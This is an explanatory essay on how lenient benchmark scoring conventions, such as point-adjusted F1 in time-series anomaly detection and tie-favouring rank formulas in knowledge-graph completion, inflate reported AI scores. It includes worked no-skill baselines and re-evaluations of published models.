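# How lenient scoring conventions become entrenched and inflate measured AI progress

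## What a score means and how a scoring rule can be too lenient

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Its scoring rule is the procedure that turns a system's outputs and the reference answers into a number. Claims about progress in AI rest largely on these numbers. When a new system scores higher than the last one, researchers conclude that the field has advanced. That conclusion doesn't follow if the rule rewards something other than skill. Since the late 2010s, several research communities have for years used rules that give a respectable score to a detector that outputs random numbers or an agent that does nothing.

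*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces AI benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted to know whether the AI work it funded was making progress and had researchers compete on shared problems with held-back test data. The paper describes a benchmark as having four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and test portions, a scoring rule (which it calls an "evaluation metric") and a public leaderboard. A scoring convention is a scoring rule that a community uses by default, usually to keep new results comparable with old ones.

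A benchmark score is often a plain average of the results on each test item. If the items are independent of the system, drawn at random from one population and numerous enough, the average is a good estimate of how the system would score on further items of the same kind under the same rule. Concluding that "the field is getting better at recognising images" requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only together with assumptions A. One such assumption is that the scoring rule credits the ability in question and little else. If that assumption is false, a larger test set makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make the score a better measure of the ability.

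### Errors, thresholds and F1

In anomaly detection, for example, a detector reads a stream of measurements, say from a spacecraft or a server, and gives each time point a number for how abnormal it looks. It flags every point whose number is above a cut-off called the decision threshold. Human labels mark which points really were anomalous, and prevalence is the share of all points that were anomalous.

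Comparing flags with labels gives four counts, which Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, set out in a survey of twenty scoring rules for this field. A true positive (TP) is an anomalous point that the detector flagged, and a false positive (FP) is a normal point that it flagged. A false negative (FN) is an anomalous point that it missed; a true negative (TN) is a normal point that it left alone. From these come the usual measures:

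- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that were right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalous points that the detector flagged.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one.

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone, because a detector can get a recall of 1 by flagging every point and a precision of 1 by flagging only the most obvious anomaly. F1 is meant to prevent both tricks and largely does, but because it includes precision, it also depends on how common positives are. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases and a classifier that flags 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. Its precision is 0.6 when ten of the cases are positive and 0.33 when five are, even though it is equally good at telling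 positives from negatives.

Two other measures don't depend on a single threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked anomalous point gets a higher number than a randomly picked normal one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall in the same way. A detector that outputs random numbers gets an ROC area of 0.5 on any data, but its precision-recall area equals the prevalence, as Saito and Rehmsmeier point out. A precision-recall area of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on balanced data, but far better than chance when one point in a hundred is anomalous.

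### The score of a system with no skill

A no-skill system produces random, constant or empty output, which carries no information about the right answer. The no-skill score is what such a system gets under a given scoring rule on given data, and almost no other score can be interpreted without it.

Weather forecasters met this problem first. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research body, describes how Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States in March 1884. He claimed an overall accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%, depending on the time and district. A critic replied that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. This kind of comparison is now routine enough that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, includes a baseline classifier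 that ignores its inputs and returns either a constant or a random guess.

If 50 of 1,000 time points are anomalous, the prevalence is 5%. A detector that flags every point has 50 true positives, 950 false positives and no false negatives. Its precision is 0.05, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 × 0.05 × 1 / 1.05, or about 0.095. An F1 of 0.3 is therefore roughly three times the score of this useless detector. At a prevalence of 20%, flagging every point gives an F1 of about 0.33, so a detector with an F1 of 0.3 would score worse than the useless one.

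*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a system with no skill gets its highest expected F1 by flagging every point. Let *a* be the number of anomalous points, *b* the prevalence and *c* the number of points that the system flags without any information. On average *cb* of the flags are right, so the expected F1 is 2*cb* / (*a* + *c*), which rises with *c*. In the example, flagging 50 points at random gives 0.05, flagging 500 gives 0.091 and flagging all 1,000 gives 0.095. In general the maximum is 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

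| Prevalence | Accuracy, flagging nothing | F1, flagging everything | F1, random flags at the true rate | ROC area, random numbers | Precision-recall area, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The choice of no-skill system matters too. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, uses a baseline that flags texts at random at the label's true rate. The label "liberty" has a prevalence of 19.23%, so its baseline F1 is 0.19. Flagging every text would have scored 0.32. A classifier scoring 0.30 would comfortably beat the random baseline but lose to flagging everything, which is a reason to compare against the strongest no-skill system available.

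### Three routes to leniency

A scoring rule is lenient when it credits outputs that do not show the ability it is meant to measure, so a method with no skill can score high. Point-by-point F1 at 5% prevalence is fairly safe because the no-skill score is only 0.095, which leaves plenty of room for better methods to score higher. Small changes to the rule can remove that room, and the cases that follow show three ways this happens.

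Some scoring rules credit a system with more than it did. Sørbø and Ruocco describe a segment-wise version of F1 that counts stretches of time instead of points. An anomalous stretch is a true positive if the detector flagged any point in it, and a flagged stretch is a false positive only if it touches no anomaly. The detector that flags everything produces a single flagged stretch that touches every anomaly, so it has perfect precision and recall. Its F1 rises from 0.095 to 1 with no change in its output. Point adjustment is a related rule that counts every point of an anomalous segment as detected if any one of them is flagged. The handling of ties can also inflate a score. If a system gives every case the same number, it hasn't ranked them, but its ROC area is 1 if the scoring program breaks each tie in favour of the right answer. Averaging over the possible orders gives 0.5.

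In **oracle selection**, the evaluator uses the true answers to choose which output, threshold or attempt to score. Anomaly detection researchers typically report F1 at the threshold that gives the best result, which they can find only by using the labels. Sørbø and Ruocco call this score an upper limit on what the detector could achieve. The gain for a no-skill system may be modest. At 5% prevalence, random flagging at the true rate gives an F1 of 0.05, and the best threshold gives about 0.095. But combined with the segment-wise rule, choosing the best threshold always gives a score of 1, whatever numbers the detector produced. Pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, applies the same kind of selection to attempts.

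**Permissive matching.** When a system answers in free text or writes a program, its output may be checked against the reference by a word-overlap formula, a set of software tests or a judge model, which is a language model that marks another system's answers. Any of these can accept outputs it should reject. The usual check on a judge model is its F1 score, which can hide this fault because it ignores true negatives. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that a judge can be poor at recognising bad answers and still get a high F1. By the formula above, if 90% of the answers in the checking set are correct, a judge that approves everything scores 0.95.

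### Wrong levels, wrong rankings, false trends

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) begins with two things a user may want to know about a model: whether it is good enough, and whether it is better than some alternative. A lenient rule can make one answer wrong without affecting the other. Claims about progress also compare this year's systems with those of some years ago, and that comparison can go wrong independently.

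Suppose a system truly solves a share *s* of its tasks and the scoring rule also gives credit for a share *f* of its failures. The reported score is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*. If *f* is 0.4 for every system, one that solves 20% of the tasks scores 0.52 and one that solves 60% scores 0.76. Both scores are badly inflated, but their order is right. A threefold improvement raises the score by less than 50%, so the rule understates progress. A rule that adds the same amount to every score does even less harm because it also preserves the differences between systems.

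Rankings become unreliable when *f*, the share of failures that receive credit, varies between systems. A system that solves 30% of its tasks and gets credit for half of its failures scores 0.65, ahead of one that solves 50% and gets credit for a tenth of its failures, which scores 0.55. A false trend requires *f* to grow over time, either because developers have learned what the rule rewards or because a looser rule has replaced a stricter one. If the true solve rate *s* stays at 0.2, a rise in *f* from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the reported score from 0.28 to 0.60. A high no-skill score therefore proves that the score levels are unreliable, but showing that the wrong systems won or that progress was imaginary requires separate evidence.

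Some evidence suggests that model rankings are more stable than scores. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt reports that when researchers retrained the main image classifiers of the 2010s on a deliberately dissimilar dataset, the order of the models stayed the same, although accuracies generally do not carry over from one dataset to another. Hardt makes an exception for current language-model benchmarks that pool many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones. The image experiments also changed the data rather than the scoring rule, so they are only limited evidence that rankings hold under a rule that some systems exploit more than others.

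In *K-Bench* (2026), Brueckner, Patel and colleagues at K-Dense, a company with a scientific-agent product, ran nine models on 178 real user requests and had three judge models score all 1,602 results. The judges broadly agreed on the order of the systems, although two preferred a different model to the one with the highest pooled average. They disagreed more on how high the scores should be. A score of 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits, and zero, one or two models averaged at least 8, depending on the judge. Because the requests had no reference answers, the comparison would not have revealed a bias shared by all three judges.

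### When leniency is reasonable, and the opposite error

Each of the lenient rules looked reasonable. Labels are often imprecise. Sørbø and Ruocco note that anomalies rarely have a definite start and end outside synthetic data, and an alarm that comes a few time steps off may still be useful to an engineer. A correct free-form answer can be worded in many ways. Some users need only one success in several attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing systems that act over many steps, recommends pass@k for tools where one working solution is enough, and a measure of consistency where customers expect the same result every time.

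Tolerance also raises the scores of systems that guess. Sørbø and Ruocco discuss a rule that accepts flags within a set distance of a labelled anomaly. In the work that proposed the rule, precision and recall rose sharply as the distance grew, but a random detector's scores rose more, and the statistical significance of the result fell. The dataset used there had many short anomalies, which makes the effect unusually strong. Still, it suggests that a fair way to judge any allowance is to measure how much it raises the score of a system with no skill.

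Scoring rules that are too strict mark good work wrong. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers, Anthropic found a grader rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, the score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95%. Grading fixes explain only part of the gain, because the model also got a less restrictive scaffold, the software through which it uses tools. The benchmark's page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, attributes the jump to the scaffold "especially after fixing a few grading errors". Strict rules can also distort rankings. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation group METR that told agents to reach a stated score but failed those that reached it without exceeding it, so models that ignored the instruction scored higher than those that followed it.

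A scoring rule can also distort a trend. SWE-bench Verified is a set of software repairs marked by automatic tests, and the best score on it had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. If none of those tests could be passed honestly, even a flawless programmer would score only about 84%, and that ceiling may explain much of the apparent slowdown.

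The successor, SWE-Bench Pro, was too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. An automated review put the broken share at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%. The best models were passing 80.3% of all tasks, so at least 8 in every hundred tasks were broken and still passed by the automated count, or at least 14 by the engineers' count. Some of those passes may reflect sound work or a lucky guess at an unstated requirement. But the errors from overly strict and overly lenient tests do not necessarily cancel out.

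## 2018–2021: Point adjustment becomes the standard in anomaly detection

Point adjustment began as a convenience for website operators. A large internet company records its page views, orders and number of users online every minute, and its operators want an alert when one of these figures behaves strangely. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (Xu, Chen et al., 2018) presented Donut, a detector for such data that researchers at Tsinghua University built with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The paper also introduced point adjustment as a new way of scoring detectors, and the method spread well beyond web services.

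A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered by time. Many time-series anomaly detectors use a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data, and they rate a point as more abnormal the worse its reconstruction is. Real faults usually last a while, so human labelers mark unbroken runs of anomalous points, called anomalous segments. In data recorded every minute, a half-hour fault is a segment of 30 points. If a detector flags only the first three, its point-by-point recall on that segment is 0.1, even though an operator would already be investigating the fault.

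### The rule and the reason for it

Xu and colleagues argued that operators don't care about point-by-point scores and are satisfied with an alert anywhere in an anomalous segment "if the delay is not too long". Other researchers had proposed scoring rules with this in mind, but few people used them, probably because they were too complicated. Xu and colleagues chose a simpler rule. If the detector flags at least one point in an anomalous segment, every point in that segment counts as flagged; otherwise, the whole segment counts as missed. Flags outside the segments stay as they are, and precision, recall and F1 follow from the adjusted flags as usual.

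Their illustration has ten one-minute points, two anomalous segments and a threshold of 0.5:

| Minute | Anomalous? | Detector's rating | Flagged? | Flagged after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | 0.4 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | 0.3 | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | 0.2 | no | no |
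| 8 | yes | 0.3 | no | no |
| 9 | yes | 0.4 | no | no |
| 10 | yes | 0.3 | no | no |

Before adjustment, two of the four flags are right and the detector has found two of the six anomalous points, so precision is 0.5, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.40. The adjustment adds a flag at minute 3 because the detector caught that segment a minute later. Now three of five flags are right and three of six anomalous points count as found, so precision rises to 0.6, recall to 0.5 and F1 to 0.55.

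The argument about operators justifies the higher recall but not the higher precision, since the operator still had to deal with the detector's two false alarms. Precision rose only because the adjustment added a correct flag that the detector never produced. Sørbø and Ruocco call this a seemingly unintended flaw. In their illustration, a detector raises two short alerts, only one of which falls inside a single long anomaly. F1 is 0.17 before adjustment and 0.95 after.

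Xu and colleagues measured how late alerts came, which was one minute for the first segment in the example. They reported each method's average delay separately from its score, and judged the delay acceptable for all but one method, a variant of Donut that also had a much lower F1. But the adjustment had no time limit, so an alert in the last minute of a segment earned as much credit as one in the first.

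### Choosing the threshold with the answers in hand

Xu and colleagues made a second lenient choice in the same paper. They calculated F1 at every possible threshold on the test data and reported the highest value, which they called the best F-score. This is oracle selection, and they openly described the result as a model's best possible performance on a particular test set. They preferred it to an average over all thresholds because an operator needs one threshold that works very well rather than many that work fairly well.

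In the ten-minute example, lowering the threshold to 0.4 flags one point in the second segment, at minute 9, and point adjustment then counts all three of the segment's points as detected. Recall becomes 1, precision 0.67 and the adjusted F1 0.80. The evaluator would report this F1 because it is the highest at any threshold, but an operator using a threshold of 0.5 would have got 0.55. The example exaggerates how easy it is to score highly, because six of its ten points are anomalous and flagging everything would already give 0.75. On the company's real data, where anomalies were rare, Donut's best F-scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.9.

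### From web traffic to servers, spacecraft and water plants

Point adjustment next appeared in *Robust Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series* (2019), which introduced OmniAnomaly, a detector that processes many measurements at once. Su and colleagues tested it on two public aerospace datasets and a new server dataset that they released. They reported an overall F1 of 0.86, 0.09 above the best competitor. Dan Pei, the corresponding author of the Donut paper, was also an author of this paper and of the 2021 paper on InterFusion, another detector, so the rule initially spread partly within one circle of researchers.

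Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026) measured how much of OmniAnomaly's score depended on the two lenient choices. In *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, they ran the original code 100 times on each of the 28 machines in the server data. They scored it with and without point adjustment, using either an automatic threshold or the best one. They did the same for principal component analysis (PCA), a much older linear method that uses correlations between measurements and ignores their order in time.

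| Average F1 on the server data | Automatic threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAnomaly, plain | 0.188 | 0.312 |
| OmniAnomaly, point-adjusted | 0.746 | 0.933 |
| PCA, plain | 0.245 | 0.485 |
| PCA, point-adjusted | 0.594 | 0.930 |

For OmniAnomaly, point adjustment adds about 0.6 to the score, and using the best threshold adds between 0.1 and 0.2. With the automatic threshold, OmniAnomaly flags only about a fifth of each anomalous segment on average, and the adjustment counts the rest of any partly flagged segment as detected. The ranking also changes, because PCA scores higher with either threshold when there is no adjustment. With adjustment, OmniAnomaly is clearly ahead under the automatic threshold, but the two methods are practically tied under the best threshold. PCA's advantage on this dataset therefore appears in the plain score but not in the adjusted one. The results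 vary a lot from machine to machine and come from a single dataset, so they don't prove that the older method is better in general.

Other groups soon adopted the rule. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) lists OmniAnomaly and two detectors from 2020, USAD and THOC, among the works that used it. The paper says the rule had become a fundamental step in evaluating such detectors, and that some studies, such as a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, had stopped reporting the plain F1.

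Sørbø and Ruocco's survey cites 16 works that used point-adjusted scores and 14 that used plain point-by-point F1. This is not a complete count, but it suggests that point adjustment was one of two common standards and never the only one. Both scores were called F1, which added to the confusion.

Point adjustment was already established when *Anomaly Transformer* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2022; the lead author is not the Xu of the Donut paper) applied what it called the "widely-used adjustment strategy", citing Donut, OmniAnomaly and THOC. In the main table, the new model ranks first against 15 others on all five datasets, with F1 between 0.92 and 0.98. The columns are labelled only precision, recall and F1, so a reader who skipped the paragraph on implementation would take these for ordinary scores.

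The adjustment may account for nearly all of the recall that paper reported on SWaT, a dataset from a scaled-down water treatment plant. The team set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the points in the validation data, the portion reserved for tuning, and reported a recall of 96.73% on the test data. According to Kim and colleagues, 12.33% of the test points are anomalous. If the detector had also flagged 0.1% of the test points, it could have found at most 0.8% of the anomalous ones, and the rest of the recall would have come from the adjustment. It may well have flagged more than 0.1% of the test points, because validation data normally contain fewer anomalies than test data. But in subeom527's *Caution* (2024), a discussion thread on the model's code page, another user wrote that the code uses the test set as the validation set for every dataset except the server data.

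The adjustment also spread through shared evaluation code. According to the instructions for *Anomaly Transformer*'s software, in a copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms, the software applies the adjustment from the 2018 paper. DeepOD, a library of anomaly detectors, has an adjustment function that was copied and modified from the InterFusion code, according to its description. The function adjusts ratings instead of flags, giving every point in an anomalous segment the highest rating in that segment. At any given threshold, this produces the same F1 as adjusting the flags, but it also changes scores that use all thresholds, such as the area under the precision-recall curve. Users in the *Caution* thread named two more models from 2023, TimesNet and One Fits All, that followed *Anomaly Transformer*'s evaluation.

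### How the delay condition disappeared

The original justification for point adjustment was conditional, and later papers tended to repeat it without the condition. *Anomaly Transformer* justifies the rule on the grounds that one abnormal point causes an alert, which makes people notice the whole segment. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) applies the argument to industry. It argues that in a power plant, what matters is whether the detector caught the anomaly, and that how often its rating exceeds the threshold matters little. It assumes that the same holds for water treatment and chemical plants, and calls point adjustment a realistic approach.

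*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), a comparison of existing methods, explains the rule by saying that one alert in a segment may be enough for a "timely reaction". But the calculation does not check whether the alert was timely. The longest anomaly in the OmniAnomaly server data lasts 3,161 minutes, or more than two days, according to Alves and colleagues. A detector that raised its first alert in the final minute would get full credit for all 3,161 points. Few web service operators would accept that delay, and the 2018 argument does not justify it.

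Some researchers did account for detection delay. Sørbø and Ruocco cite two works that used a stricter version of point adjustment, in which a detector must flag a point within the anomaly's first *k* time steps or lose credit for the whole segment, including any points it flagged later. With *k* set to 1, the detector in the ten-minute example would score zero, because its first correct alert came at the second minute of the segment. A version of OmniAnomaly's adjustment function that circulated in other projects can also calculate the average delay, but only if the user turns that option on.

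*Merlion* (2021), an open-source library for time series, offers plain and point-adjusted scores as well as the average time to detection. Its default is a different rule, which counts each detected segment as one true positive regardless of length. Its developers agreed that plain F1 doesn't measure anything operators care about. So a researcher in 2021 who accepted the 2018 argument had at least one ready-made alternative to point adjustment that didn't give more credit for longer anomalies.

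*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* reports its comparison both with and without point adjustment. In its illustration of the rule, adjustment raises the F1 for the same set of flags from 0.32 to 0.85. When a paper reports only the adjusted score, readers cannot tell whether a detector with an F1 of 0.85 flagged most of each anomaly or just one point in it.

### Longer anomalies, larger bonus

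Researchers also applied the rule to data with a much higher share of anomalous points. In the three web datasets of 2018, 0.41%, 0.59% and 1.54% of the points were anomalous. In the test data of the five benchmarks that Kim and colleagues describe as the most widely used, the share ranges from 4.21% for the server data to 12.8% for one of the spacecraft datasets. The comparison is not exact, because the 2018 figures cover each whole series, not only test data. A higher share alone raises the F1 score that a detector gets by flagging every point, from about 0.01 when 0.41% of points are anomalous to about 0.23 when 12.8% are, with or without adjustment.

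The length of the segments matters more. Sørbø and Ruocco note in a footnote that the anomalies in the 2018 paper were very short compared with those in some datasets chosen by later users of the rule. Kim and colleagues put typical benchmark segments at 100 to 5,000 points. That range is too high for the server data, where Alves and colleagues count 327 segments averaging 90 points, the shortest of them just 2 points long, but it fits the two water datasets. SWaT has 41 anomalies in 449,919 test points, 12.33% of which are anomalous, so its segments average about 1,350 points. WADI, from a small-scale water distribution network, has 15 segments averaging about 660 points.

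Suppose that a detector flags one point in every anomalous segment and raises ten false alarms for each of these hits. An operator would find that ten alerts in eleven were useless, and plain precision is 0.09. After adjustment, each hit counts as many times as the segment has points, while each false alarm still counts once:

| Segment length | Where segments of this length occur | Plain precision | Adjusted precision |
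|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | The 2018 example | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 90 points | Server data, average | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 660 points | WADI, average | 0.09 | 0.985 |
| 1,350 points | SWaT, average | 0.09 | 0.993 |

Adjusted recall is 1 in every row because the detector flagged at least one point in every anomalous segment. On three-point anomalies the adjusted F1 would be 0.38, low enough for a reader to suspect a problem. On the average SWaT anomaly it would be above 0.99, higher than the 0.94 that *Anomaly Transformer* reported on that dataset. The detector in this calculation has some skill, since it never misses an anomaly, but researchers proved in 2021 and 2022 that even random flags hit most segments this long.

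## 2018–2020: Tied scores that counted as first place in knowledge-graph completion

As point adjustment spread through anomaly detection, researchers working on databases of facts were using a scoring rule with a simpler fault. It gave a perfect score to a model that produced the same output for every question.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). The subjects and objects are called entities. Even the largest graphs are missing many facts. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that over 70% of the people in Freebase, a well-known graph, have no recorded place of birth. Knowledge-graph completion, also called link prediction, infers missing facts from the ones already in the graph.

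To test a model, researchers hold back some known facts and ask it to fill in the missing part, for example (Marie Curie, born in, ?). The model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The evaluator sorts the entities by score, and the right answer's position in the list is its rank. Researchers also test each fact with the subject missing instead of the object. In the standard filtered setting, the evaluator removes any other correct candidates before ranking, so a model isn't penalized for placing one true answer above another.

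Two measures summarise the ranks:

- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all questions. A right answer in first place earns 1, in second place 0.5 and in tenth place 0.1.
- Hits@K is the share of questions for which the right answer is among the first K candidates.

Moon, Kang and Ko (2026) give an example with three questions in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*. Model A ranks the right answers 1st, 2nd and 50th, and model B ranks them 2nd, 2nd and 5th. A scores higher on MRR (0.51 to 0.40), but B scores higher on Hits@5 (1 to 0.67). Moving one answer from second to first adds more to MRR than moving another from 50th to 5th, so a scoring rule that produces undeserved first places can raise MRR a great deal.

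### A perfect score for a constant

The usual formula ranks the right answer at one plus the number of candidates with a strictly higher score. This is its position in the sorted list if no scores are tied, but if there are ties, the formula places the right answer ahead of every candidate it ties with. If three candidates score higher than the right answer and 96 others tie with it, the formula gives a rank of 4, although the model's scores are equally consistent with any position from 4 to 100.

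Now take a model that gives all 10,000 candidates a score of 0.5. No candidate has a strictly higher score than the right answer, so its rank is 1 + 0 = 1. The same happens on every question, and the model gets a perfect MRR and a perfect Hits@K for any K. The result depends entirely on how the evaluator treats ties:

| Place of the right answer among tied candidates | Rank | Reciprocal rank | Hits@10 |
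|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 1 to 10,000 | 0.00098 on average | 0.001 on average |
| Middle | 5,000.5 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Last | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The random figure is the average of 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000. It is about five times the figure for the middle position because a few lucky high places raise the average a lot. Measured values agree with this arithmetic. *MLMLM* (Clouatre, Trempe and colleagues, 2020), a paper on filling gaps in graphs with a language model, includes a baseline that ranks entities at random. Its MRR was 0.0007 on a dataset with 14,541 entities and 0.0003 on one with 40,943. The choice of tie rule therefore moves the no-skill score from almost 0 to 1, the maximum.

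Nobody seems to have argued that ties should go to the right answer. The formula is the natural one to use when scores are decimal numbers that rarely coincide. Researchers usually didn't report how they handled ties, so Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, had to read the published code to find out how ranks were computed. They list eight works that put the right answer first among ties, two that put it last, three that used the middle position and 14 that took whatever order the sorting program produced. As a result, "MRR" didn't necessarily refer to the same measure from one paper to the next.

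### The models that produced ties

The first sign of trouble was that some gains appeared on one dataset but not on another. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) compared published scores on FB15k-237, a subset of Freebase, and WN18RR, which records relations between words. It used ConvE, a neural network from 2018, as the baseline. CapsE, a newer network, had an MRR 61% higher than ConvE's on FB15k-237 but 3% lower on WN18RR. The MRR of ConvKB, another newer network, was 22% higher on the first dataset and 42% lower on the second. RotatE and TuckER, which use simpler scoring functions, improved on ConvE by between 4% and 11% on both.

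Sun and colleagues then looked at the raw scores. On one FB15k-237 question, ConvKB gave 8,520 of the 14,541 wrong candidates exactly the same score as the right answer. Over the whole test set, an average of 125 candidates tied with the right answer for ConvKB and 197 for CapsE, compared with 0.002 for ConvE.

They traced the ties to a standard component of neural networks called a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. When the networks processed correct triples, 87% of the ReLU outputs were zero in ConvKB and 92% in CapsE, against 41% in ConvE. Two candidates may differ before this step, but if nearly all their numbers become zero, the difference disappears and the network gives both the same score.

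To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues scored each model under three protocols. TOP puts the right answer ahead of the candidates it ties with, BOTTOM puts it behind them, and RANDOM puts it in a random place. They recommended RANDOM because someone who has to choose between equally scored candidates can only pick one at random. These are the MRRs on FB15k-237:

| Model | Published | TOP | RANDOM | BOTTOM |
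|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| TuckER | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

TuckER, RotatE and ConvE were unaffected. CapsE lost about 70% of its TOP score and ConvKB about 40%. The three models with the highest published scores became the three lowest, so on this dataset the apparent progress beyond TuckER was false. The random draws made little difference, since MRR varied too little over five runs to show at three decimal places.

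Sun and colleagues found that KBAT's original code leaked test facts into training, and its score fell when they fixed the leak. Ties do not explain the fall, since the score is the same under all three protocols. Sun and colleagues also listed a fourth model, TransGate, as affected, but could not find its code and did not re-run it.

On WN18RR, CapsE scored 0.415 under both TOP and RANDOM, and ConvKB's score changed by only 0.002. Ties inflated the two models' MRR only on the other dataset, which explains much of why they looked strong there and ordinary or weak on WN18RR.

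Rossi and colleagues reached similar results in a larger comparison of 16 models. Only ConvKB, CapsE and, to a much smaller extent, CrossE were sensitive to the treatment of ties. On FB15k-237, CapsE ranked the right answer first on 49% of questions under the lenient rule and on 7% when tied candidates shared their average rank. On YAGO3-10, a larger dataset, it behaved almost exactly like the constant model in the example above, with an MRR of 1.000 under the lenient rule and 0.000 under the average one. CapsE's developers had not used YAGO3-10 and never claimed the perfect score, which Rossi and colleagues obtained with training settings they chose by hand.

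They also tested the explanation by replacing CapsE's ReLUs with a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. On FB15k, the older and larger version of FB15k-237, the original network had scored 0.735 under the lenient rule and 0.087 under the average one. The altered network scored 0.290 and 0.289. The gap almost vanished and the stricter score more than tripled, so the ties had been hiding a weakness that a developer could partly fix. ReLUs were a main cause of the gap but probably not the only one, since a gap of 0.269 remained on YAGO3-10.

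CrossE's ties came from rounding. Its last step maps every score into the range from 0 to 1, and very large scores land so close to 1 that the computer stores them as the same number. Skipping that step during evaluation removed nearly all of the discrepancy, and doing so cannot change the true order of the candidates.

### A symbolic method that scored too well

Counting ties as first place also helped systems other than neural networks. In *A Comparative Study of Distributional and Symbolic Paradigms for Relational Learning*, Dumančić, García-Durán and Niepert (2018) compared models that represent entities as lists of numbers with older methods that learn logical rules. Their rule learner, TILDE, did surprisingly well at completing knowledge graphs. They later issued a corrected version because the result came from the treatment of ties.

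TILDE normally outputs only true or false. To get a ranking, Dumančić and colleagues gave each candidate the confidence of the rule that had produced it, so all candidates from one rule had the same score. Some rules covered an enormous number of candidates, because TILDE learns rules that fit its training examples and can learn one that doesn't constrain the answer. For example, a rule might predict that X was born in Y if X has a parent who has a job. Y doesn't appear in the condition, so every entity in the graph qualifies as a birthplace. They all tie, and the lenient formula ranks the correct one first.

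Manuel Fink of the University of Mannheim proposed the expected rank as a remedy, which is the average of the best and worst positions that the right answer could take among its ties. This equals one plus the number of higher-scoring candidates plus half the number of tied ones. In the earlier example, with three higher and 96 tied, it gives 1 + 3 + 48 = 52. After the correction, TILDE had the right answer in its top ten on 28% of FB15k-237 questions and 16% of WN18RR questions, compared with 50% and 52% for ConvE. This reversed the conclusion, although the caption of the corrected table still describes TILDE as the higher scorer.

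The corrected version refers readers to Sun and colleagues, so it cannot be older than their paper. But it credits Fink and two Mannheim colleagues with helping to find the mistake, which suggests an independent discovery. *Graph Pattern Entity Ranking Model for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2019) dealt with ties several months before Sun and colleagues did. Its scores are counts of how often a pattern occurs in the graph, so many entities tie, and it introduced "distributed rankings" to handle the ties.

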